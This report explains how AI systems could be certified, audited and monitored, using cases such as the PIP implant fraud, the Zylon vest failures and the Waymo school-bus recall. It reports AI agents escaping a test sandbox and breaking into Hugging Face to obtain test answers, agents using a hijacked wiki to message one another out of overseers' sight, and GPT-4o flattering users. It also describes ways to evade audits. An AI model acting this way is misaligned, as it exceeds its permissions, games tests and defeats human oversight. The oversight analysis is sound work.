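The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, a certification body that a government has appointed for this work. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

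PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that the company made its own gel and that he had told employees to hide it from inspectors (Richards, *Breast Implants Arrest Made*).

In late 2009, the French health products agency, Afssaps, noticed an abnormal rise in ruptured implants. Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) describes how its inspectors went to PIP in March 2010, found that the gel was not the one PIP had declared, and stopped sales of the implants less than two weeks later. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, one of the inspectors testifies that PIP had hidden the fraud well and that he might not have found it without photographs.

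Business records might have been an easier way to discover that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown this. A company can hide a few drums of unapproved silicone before an audit, but it is harder to make its purchases of approved silicone match the number of implants it sells.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law at the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to inspect without notice, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

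After the scandal, the EU made unannounced audits compulsory. *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities*, by the Swedish notified body RISE, puts the minimum at one per five-year certificate period, in addition to announced annual audits. UL would usually make at least 20 unannounced visits to a kettle factory over five years.

With one unannounced audit every five years, a new fraud would run for two and a half years on average before the next audit. If each audit had a 50% chance of finding the fraud, it would take seven and a half years on average to detect.

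### What counts as the factory for an AI system

Since every copy of a model has the same weights, the closest thing to a production line is the serving system, which assembles the AI system's parts for each request. An inspector would therefore spend more time examining servers and deployment records than walking around offices, and could do much of the work remotely.

The parts of a deployed AI system may belong to different companies. For a bank's chatbot, one company may develop the model, another may run the servers, and the bank may write the instructions. UL handles a similar situation when a manufacturer makes circuit boards at one factory and assembles appliances at another. Its field engineers inspect the boards only at the factory that makes them. An AI scheme could divide its inspections in the same way, as long as somebody also checks how the parts work together.

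The table lists what an inspector could compare with the certification record. Many of these items also appear in the list of access types in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies.

| What to compare | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Calculate a hash (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) on the live servers and compare it with the certified one |
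| System instructions | Send a request from an ordinary account, then have the company show the full text that reached the model |
| Filters | Check the version and settings, then send requests that the certified filters blocked |
| Serving configuration | Read the routing rules, randomness settings and tool permissions on servers that the inspector chooses |
| Change log | Pick some dates and compare the log with the automatic records of the software that installs updates |
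| Complaint file | Submit a few complaints from ordinary accounts before the visit and see whether they are in the file |

Some of these checks can cover far more than a factory inspector could. If 1% of a company's 2,000 servers have the wrong weights, checking 20 at random has an 18% chance of finding at least one, but a program can check all 2,000.

An AI company is harder to surprise than a factory. PIP's employees had to hide physical gel, whereas an AI company could restore the certified instructions on all its servers before the inspection begins. The inspector therefore needs records from before the visit, stored so that the company can't alter them without leaving a trace.

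A dishonest company could also report the right hash while running different weights. Trusted hardware would make this much harder, and the inspector could use the outside identity tests described earlier to check whether the live service behaves like the certified model.

### Why matching records are not enough

Inspectors with inside access can find things that no customer would see. For example, a company might route requests from known testers to a better model, much as Volkswagen's cars turned on their full emissions controls when they detected a test. The testers would notice nothing wrong, but an inspector could read the routing rule. An inspector might also discover that the company had switched off a filter for one large customer, or had run a safety test five times and published only the best result.

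The change log can also help find honest mistakes. The Claude Code fault that appeared only after an hour of inactivity was hard to find by sending prompts. Someone who knew that a recent update had changed how the software handled its earlier reasoning would have had a much better idea of what to test.

Matching records show only that the company is still running the certified system, which may have had a fault from the start. A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software chains many of its actions together.

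A mismatch is also harder to interpret for an AI model than for body armour. An inspector who finds a layer missing from a vest has good reason to expect weaker protection, but a different hash or a failed identity test doesn't show whether the model became worse. The certification body still has to test the system's behaviour, just as NIJ's programme shoots at the vests it inspects.

### UL 3115 and ISO/IEC 42001

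UL published UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for products that use AI, on 31 October 2025, according to UL Solutions' announcement of its AI certification service. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* covers customer-service applications based on language models. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certificates, issued to Qcells for an energy management system and to Omniconn for a smart-building platform.

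UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for AI safety certificates give it many of the rights it has at a factory that makes certified kettles. UL may inspect a customer's sites with or without notice. The customer must keep a record of all complaints, show UL that record on request, and tell UL about any change to the product. A certificate lasts three years, with surveillance scheduled annually.

That is much less frequent than the usual four visits a year for appliances, even though AI products can change much faster. The surveillance's stated purpose is to confirm that the customer has adequate processes for keeping the product in conformity. The terms set no minimum number of unannounced visits.

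The evaluation also depends heavily on what the customer submits. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, says UL currently delivers these services "entirely through document review", without physical testing. In the same interview he says "we test how a system responds under different conditions", so it isn't clear whether UL runs any software tests itself. Reviewing documents can show that a company forgot a safeguard, but it is a weak defence against fraud. For example, PIP's manufacturing files described the right gel while the company used a different one.

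UL also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for this certification, a certificate is typically valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits on dates that suit both sides. A customer can postpone an audit without a fee if it gives at least 30 days' notice. UL can also inspect without warning. The customer must report material changes to its models, data or operating environment before deploying them. The terms state that the certificate does not guarantee the safety of any particular AI system.

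Lance Miller, who directs the centre that runs the body-armour programme, describes the same limitation in ISO 9001, a quality-management standard. In an interview with the National Institute of Justice, he says that a manufacturer can make its pens the same way every time, yet "your pen may not write".

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI certification should depend on independently verified outcomes in real use, both benefits and harms. Such outcomes would be better evidence of safety than a process audit. But someone would have to measure them, and even the largest providers have trouble counting failures in their own traffic.

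### Deeper audits and legal powers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, since a well-behaved public chatbot says little about a riskier model that its developer uses internally. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | Main forms of access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
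| 2 | Months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

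They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately.

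Kettle factories routinely have unannounced inspections, while AI companies would have them regularly only at level 4. That level is meant to catch a company that will use every opportunity to deceive its auditors, which is much harder than checking thermostats. But a certification body could make surprise checks of an AI model's weights, instructions and filters without first solving that whole problem. Auditors at level 2 would already verify that the models they examine are the ones in use.

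Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring between visits to detect configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but its instructions, filters or routing change.

Governments can demand access that a company has not agreed to by contract. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where they need this for their work. They can get the source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have already exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

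EU product law allows market surveillance authorities to inspect sites unannounced, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them carry out these inspections remotely. The article does not mention model weights, which determine far more of a language model's behaviour than its source code does.

### Secrecy, security, skill and pay

AI companies have reason to worry that an inspector could reveal trade secrets, but many checks expose very little. For example, a hash can show that the weights match without revealing them. For sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, in which a small team reads the material in a closed environment and stays out of any decision where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. It is best to agree on confidentiality terms before the first visit. UL doesn't let customers make inspectors sign extra confidentiality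 agreements at the door, which customers could otherwise use to delay inspections.

Security is a more difficult problem. Each additional person with access to the weights could steal them, and an impostor could exploit a rule that staff must admit unexpected visitors immediately. The company can confirm the inspector's identity with the certification body and keep the weights on its own computers while the inspector runs the checks. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and UK AISI of software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but it has so far been tried only on small systems that were not in production.

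Inspectors also need the right skills. A UL field engineer works from a written description and doesn't need to know how to design a kettle. An AI inspector could check hashes, settings and logs in much the same way, but judging whether an unexpected change is dangerous takes far more expertise. Many people with that expertise own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

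The objection about pay has the most historical support. PIP could choose its own notified body, and an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract. Rules in other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. There are so few leading AI companies that a specialist auditor would struggle to keep each client below that share. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

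Liability might give auditors a reason to be strict, but UL limits its liability for both AI services to the fees the customer has paid.

NIJ's programme is a better model. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, but NIJ funds the programme's administration, and the inspectors work under contract to the programme. An AI certification scheme could similarly collect fees from all certified companies and assign the inspectors itself.

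## Complaints and incident reports

NIJ began surprise inspections of body-armour factories some years after a certified vest failed to protect a police officer. The programme's own checks had given no warning of that failure. Customers see far more of a product's use than a certification body does, so their reports can reveal faults that every other check has missed.

### The vest that failed in Forest Hills

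On 23 June 2003, a drug suspect shot Edward Limbacher, a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, in the arm and the abdomen. The bullet that hit his abdomen went through his vest, which was made mainly of Zylon, a very strong synthetic fibre. Limbacher survived with severe injuries. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2006), this was the first reported case of a bullet penetrating a compliant vest that was designed to stop it.

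NIJ checked whether the bullet had been unusually fast and found that it had not. But yarns from the vest's back panel were up to 30% weaker than yarns from new armour. (The front panel, which the bullet had gone through, was evidence in the criminal case, so NIJ could not test it.)

NIJ then tried to reproduce the failure with 32 panels of the same type. Half were new, and the other half spent five months in a chamber with controlled temperature and humidity, until their fibres were as weak as those in Limbacher's back panel. Testers shot each panel six times, and none of the 192 bullets went through.

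By the earlier formulas, 32 panels without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 9%, counting panels rather than shots. That is a reasonable conclusion about panels like the ones NIJ tested, but the panels police officers were wearing were different.

The National Institute of Justice next collected Zylon vests that officers had worn, and its *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005) gives the results for 103 used vests of various models. Sixty of them (58%) let at least one bullet through, and only four met every requirement for new armour. The second batch included 53 vests less than five years old, the usual warranty period, and 35 of those let a bullet through. Neither a vest's age nor its appearance predicted whether it would fail.

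The first sample misled NIJ because it contained no worn panels. Bad luck can't explain the difference, since the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in a trillion if those 32 panels had been as likely to fail as the used vests.

The artificial ageing was meant to make up for that, but it was probably too mild. NIJ stopped the ageing when the fibres matched a panel that had lost up to 30% of its strength, but yarns from 22 of the used vests had lost 41% on average and 61% in the worst case. Later research suggested that moisture and light together break down the Zylon molecule, whereas NIJ's account of the chamber mentions only temperature and humidity. In 2006, NIJ still couldn't say exactly why Limbacher's vest had failed.

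The 58% figure is not a good estimate for all Zylon vests. NIJ chose the first 28 used vests as worst cases. For the second batch, it wanted a representative sample of nearly 500 but obtained fewer than 80, partly because manufacturers were already buying vests back. More than 240,000 Zylon vests may have been in use. Even with these limits, the test results were ample reason to act.

Until August 2005, NIJ's standard tested only new armour. NIJ then began requiring manufacturers to show that a model would keep working throughout its warranty period, or to have a company officer certify in writing that the company had evidence for this. TechBeat's *30 Years, 3,000 Saves* (2006) reports that NIJ also named Zylon as a material that appeared to create a risk of death or serious injury. Models containing it lost their compliant status unless the manufacturer could prove that they would last.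 The Department of Justice (2005) made $33.6 million available for replacement vests and told officers to keep wearing their old ones until replacements arrived, since a weakened vest was better than none.

More than two years had passed since the shooting. The US government later alleged that Toyobo, the only manufacturer of Zylon, had known since at least 2001 that the fibre degraded quickly in normal heat and humidity. It also alleged that Toyobo published misleading data, which delayed the government's findings by several years. Toyobo paid $66 million to settle these claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, and no court determined whether it was liable. Aaron Westrick, a former employee of the company that made Limbacher's vest, filed one of the two lawsuits. A certification body should therefore make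 it easy for a manufacturer's employees, as well as its customers, to complain.

The factory inspections that NIJ added later would probably not have caught this fault, because the inspectors pick newly made vests.

### How five reports can beat a large sample

Suppose people use an AI service 100 million times, it fails seriously once per million uses, and 5% of the people affected report it. The service fails about 100 times, so about five reports arrive. The chance of receiving at least one is over 99%.

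If one conversation in a million contains a failure, a reviewer would have to read five million random conversations to expect to see five failures. Reports are much more efficient because the people affected have already found the failures, and these people can also report kinds of failure that no tester has thought to define.

One report was enough to start the Zylon investigation because it was serious and specific. NIJ knew which vest had failed and could examine the gun and the bullets. Five vague complaints that a chatbot "gave bad advice" would be much less useful.

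The number of reports also doesn't show how often a product fails. Five reports could come from 100 failures if people reported 5% of them, or from 500 if they reported 1%. If reports double after a newspaper writes about the problem, the product may be no worse than before.

### How many side effects go unreported

The best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a drug regulator, and researchers can compare these reports with the cases they find by following patients closely. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, so the 5% reporting rate in the example above is realistic for medicine.

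Reporting rates also varied widely between studies. In the middle half of them, people reported between 2% and 18% of side effects, so five reports could represent anywhere from about 28 to 250 cases. A regulator who multiplies every count by a standard factor will often be badly wrong.

Some cases produce too many reports. A patient, a doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same side effect, and unless somebody notices the matching details, it will be counted as three cases. Reports of an AI failure can multiply much faster. If a screenshot of a bad reply spreads on social media, hundreds of people who weren't part of the conversation may complain about it.

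Many AI complaints are also hard to verify. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a genuine reply because the output is partly random or the provider has changed the system. A good complaint form would record the time, the product version and an identifier for the conversation, and ask for permission to read it. The provider could then look up what the system did. If the certification body receives the complaint first, it should get the same information before the provider's records expire.

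### Comparing what people complain about

Drug regulators can use reports by comparing what they are about, even if they don't know how many people take a drug or how many side effects go unreported. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of one product's reports that mention a particular problem, divided by the share of all other products' reports that mention it.

The table shows an invented example for AI assistants:

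| Product | Reports of wrong medicine doses | All other reports | Total | Share about doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 480 | 500 | 4% |
| All other assistants | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

The PRR is 4% divided by 0.5%, or 8. Wrong doses make up eight times as large a share of complaints about Assistant A as of complaints about the others.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation*, suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a standard statistical test (chi-squared) gives a value of at least 4. The example passes, with a chi-squared value above 80. When they applied these criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, they found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.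 The method can find real side effects, but many of the signals it produces are not new.

If Assistant A's users are only half as likely to complain as other people, both its dose reports and its total reports fall by half, so the PRR stays the same. This holds only if they are equally reluctant to report every kind of problem. A news story about Assistant A's dosing mistakes would encourage people to report those in particular, and would raise the PRR even if the mistakes had not become more common.

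Unrelated complaints can also hide a problem. Suppose the developer of Assistant A raises its price and receives another 1,500 complaints about the increase. Wrong doses now make up 1% of the assistant's reports instead of 4%, and the PRR drops from 8 to 2, although the assistant is as dangerous as before. An analyst could leave out complaints about price, but other kinds of complaint can have the same effect and may be harder to exclude.

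Many AI products run on the same few models, so a fault in one model may appear in dozens of products at once. If every assistant gives wrong doses equally often, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for each will be about 1, and the fault will not stand out. Calculating the ratio for the underlying model as well as for each product would make sense, but it is possible only if the reports record which model was in use.

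A high PRR is only a reason to look more closely. For example, Assistant A may be popular with nurses, who ask about doses far more often than other users.

### Failures that nobody complains about

Complaints and incident reports depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. A silent failure is one that the person affected can't recognise, and so doesn't report. If a chatbot gets a minor tax rule wrong, a user may pay slightly too much every year and never find out. If nobody reports such failures, no statistical method can recover the missing information.

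Biased rankings are especially hard to notice because the people affected usually don't see the ranking. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that an American hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

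A patient who just missed the cut-off could not have known that another patient, no sicker, had been selected. The researchers found the problem by comparing groups, using the scores and health records of thousands of patients. To find such failures, a certification body needs this kind of data or must run its own tests with matched cases, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

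Anthropic found in its study of Claude conversations that users like some failures. These are worse than failures that merely go unreported, because a provider that relies on ratings could mistake them for improvements. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was too flattering. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts and encouraged their anger.

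In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes what went wrong. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and none of the tests it used to decide on releases was specifically for flattery.

Users' complaints over the weekend led OpenAI to withdraw the new version completely within four days of its release. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

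One likely cause of the flattery was a change in training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened another training signal that had been limiting flattery. Although the ratings had rewarded the behaviour, users explained what was wrong with it in written complaints, often with a screenshot of an absurd compliment. Providers should therefore read what users write as well as count how many are satisfied.

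The flattery was common enough that a test of a few dozen prompts would probably have found it. Complaints were valuable because OpenAI didn't have that test and the flattery was obvious enough for users to recognise. A slightly less flattering model might have stayed in use for months.

### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices have had a formal reporting system for much longer. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause either. Hospitals also have some reporting duties, and anyone else can report voluntarily.

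*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. About 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, and 16% involved harm to a patient. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely to cause harm. A laboratory test of the algorithm would miss many of these problems, because they arise when a hospital connects the device to its other equipment and staff start relying on it.

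The number of reports is small, though. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked at 823 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them, and most devices had none. Some of the devices without reports may work well, but others may be making mistakes that doctors correct without telling anyone, or that nobody notices. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's database is better suited to broken hardware than to an algorithm whose accuracy has gradually declined or was always worse for one group of patients.

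*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that a certification body should monitor a product most closely soon after its release.

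These figures don't measure how often AI itself fails. Many AI-enabled devices are large machines, such as scanners, and a company may recall one because of a loose part. Devices that hospitals use heavily also have more chances to show a fault. Sixty devices had at least one recall, but the lack of complaints about the other 890 may partly reflect how little attention they received.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

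In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month.

The most useful reports came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have cameras that record drivers who pass them illegally. By late November, the district had reported 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. Five happened that month, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed the update that the recall described, but the district recorded more violations afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

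The Austin district was an unusually good source of complaints. It had video of each case, so it didn't depend on a parent remembering a number plate. It also kept recording after Waymo announced a fix, so it could tell that the fix hadn't fully worked. A certification body should do the same after a company says it has dealt with a complaint.

NHTSA also has a compulsory reporting system for automated vehicles, but it covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody. Under the version of NHTSA's standing order that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days, including those that kill somebody, send somebody to hospital or set off an airbag. They must report less serious crashes of fully automated cars monthly.

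This is a weakness, because a robotaxi may pass many stopped buses before it meets a child crossing the road. Counting dangerous manoeuvres could reveal the fault much earlier than counting injuries. The problem was not visible in Waymo's good overall crash record, described earlier.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, and its first summary, in 2022, shows that totals can mislead. Over about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, of which 273 involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. The figures also don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far people drive them.

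### What companies must report

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are more recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

The table sets out the main duties in Europe and the United States. The EU entries draw on *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and on TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. California's deadlines come from SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, and New York's come from Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

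| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | None expected before the high-risk duties begin |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | European AI Office | Confirmation of individual reports |
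| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | First summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
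| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes with automated driving or driver assistance in use | 5 days for the most serious; monthly for others involving fully automated cars | NHTSA | Individual crash reports |

The AI Act defines a serious incident broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Because an AI system can cause any of these indirectly, a biased ranking like the one in the American hospital could qualify, but only if somebody discovers it.

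The deadline under Article 73 runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. The provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. For an AI company, this probably means saving a complete copy of the faulty version before replacing it.

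The start date of Article 73 is slightly unclear. The Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably won't apply to any systems until December 2027. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Some reports will go to the European AI Office instead of national authorities, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), mainly when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

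In California, members of the public can report incidents too, but nobody can obtain companies' reports through a public records request, as LAist notes. The state's summary will be anonymised, according to Johnson (2025), so the public won't learn which models were involved. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but it also prevents outside researchers from calculating anything like a PRR, since that requires knowing which product each report is about.

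### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

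Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to an incident from July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. It isn't clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task, or whether the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under these laws.

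Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company must settle such questions before it has to report, although reports are meant to help settle them. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. A lower threshold would produce more reports of trivial events, and an authority with few staff might overlook the important ones. The extra work for companies would be small, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate.

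*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the European AI Office. It argues that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model.

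In another case from 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. TNW reports that outside researchers found this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and has filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything publicly.

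A reporting deadline doesn't help until somebody discovers the incident, and the company may then decide that it isn't serious enough to report. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The reports the Commission already had presumably lacked this information.

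## Recertification, suspension and withdrawal

Once a test, inspection or complaint confirms a failure, someone has to decide what happens to the certificate. A suspension is temporary, and the company can get the certificate reinstated. A withdrawal ends the certificate. Delisting removes the product from the public list and ends the right to use the mark. Recertification is a new assessment, which a company may need to regain a certificate or to keep one after a significant change.

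### From a failed test to the end of the label

EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) sets out what happens after an ENERGY STAR certification body reports a failed test:

1. EPA reviews the report. It can drop the case if the failure came from an administrative error or if the product missed the requirement by a trivial amount.
2. Otherwise, EPA notifies the brand owner, who has 20 days to respond and can dispute the result with new information. EPA may decide that more testing is necessary.
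3. EPA makes its decision. A brand owner who loses a dispute can appeal immediately.
4. EPA tells the certification body to withdraw the certification, and adds the model to a public list of disqualified products.
5. The brand owner must immediately stop shipping units with the label, stop labelling new ones, and cover or remove the labels on units it still controls. It must also remove the label from its marketing.

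Under EPA's 2025 rules, the certification body also withdraws certification from the other models in the same family. This is fair because the company could use a test of one model as evidence for the whole family.

A company can't reuse the model number of a disqualified product for a new certified one. If it improved the product without changing the number, the restrictions apply to the improved units too. A customer looking at the box can't tell which version is inside. A similar rule for AI services could require a new version number for every repaired system.

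The procedure is slow. After the laboratory issues its report, the certification body has 20 business days to issue its own and two more to notify EPA. With the brand owner's 20 days, the process can take about seven weeks, not counting EPA's review or a dispute. The product can keep its label throughout.

A seven-week delay does little harm if a refrigerator uses slightly too much electricity. But an AI service with 10 million conversations a day and one serious failure per million would have about 500 more serious failures in that time. A scheme for AI therefore needs a way to suspend a certificate before hearing the dispute, at least when the failure is dangerous.

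### Products that keep the label

After disqualification, the brand owner must tell its distributors that the model failed, but the minimum requirements don't include taking back products already sold to customers. EPA can ask for more, depending on factors such as how many units the company made and how much consumers spent on them.

In 2020, EPA searched online for 527 models that it had disqualified the year before. EPA's *2020 ENERGY STAR Disqualified Products Online Assessment* (2021) reports that 307 of them still appeared with the ENERGY STAR name or logo, on 1,351 web pages. Only 46 of these pages belonged to the brand owners. Retailers ran 1,189, and about a third of those pages belonged to "grey market" sellers outside the brand owner's distribution chain.

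EPA got 18 of the 20 brand owners with mistakes on their own websites to correct them. It barred companies that didn't respond from certifying new products, and ended its partnership with two that had repeatedly ignored it. It had much less influence over product review sites, and called seeking corrections from them "resource-intensive and often futile".

An AI certificate could have the same problem. A company might build a product on a certified model and keep advertising the certificate long after the certification body had withdrawn it.

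### Who pays, and why a certifier may hesitate

When a product fails a test, brand owners, who already pay for the testing, have to relabel it and may lose sales. Retailers have to correct their listings. Customers who already own the product keep paying higher electricity bills unless the company compensates them.

A certification body may hesitate to withdraw a certificate because a withdrawal, like a failed re-test, can embarrass it or lose it a client. It could also face a legal dispute.

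Some hesitation to withdraw a certificate is justified, because suddenly turning off an AI system could harm patients if a hospital has reorganised its work around it. A certification body needs milder options, such as narrowing the certificate's scope or requiring human review, because it will be reluctant to act if it can only withdraw the certificate.

ENERGY STAR reduces the conflict of interest by leaving the decision to EPA. EPA also hears of a failure before the company does, so the company has no chance to persuade the certification body not to report it. An AI scheme could copy both rules.

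### Three changes in one month

A certification body must also decide what to do when nothing has failed but the product has changed. Consider an AI system that helps emergency departments decide which patients to treat first. It runs on the provider's servers, and a nurse enters the patient's symptoms to get a suggested priority. In one month, the provider makes three changes:

- New instructions tell the system to ask fewer questions, because nurses found it slow.
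- A new filter blocks conversations about self-harm, including some about patients who have taken an overdose.
- A version retrained on recent patients replaces the old one.

The technical identity tests described earlier might detect all three changes, but they can't show which ones should require a new assessment.

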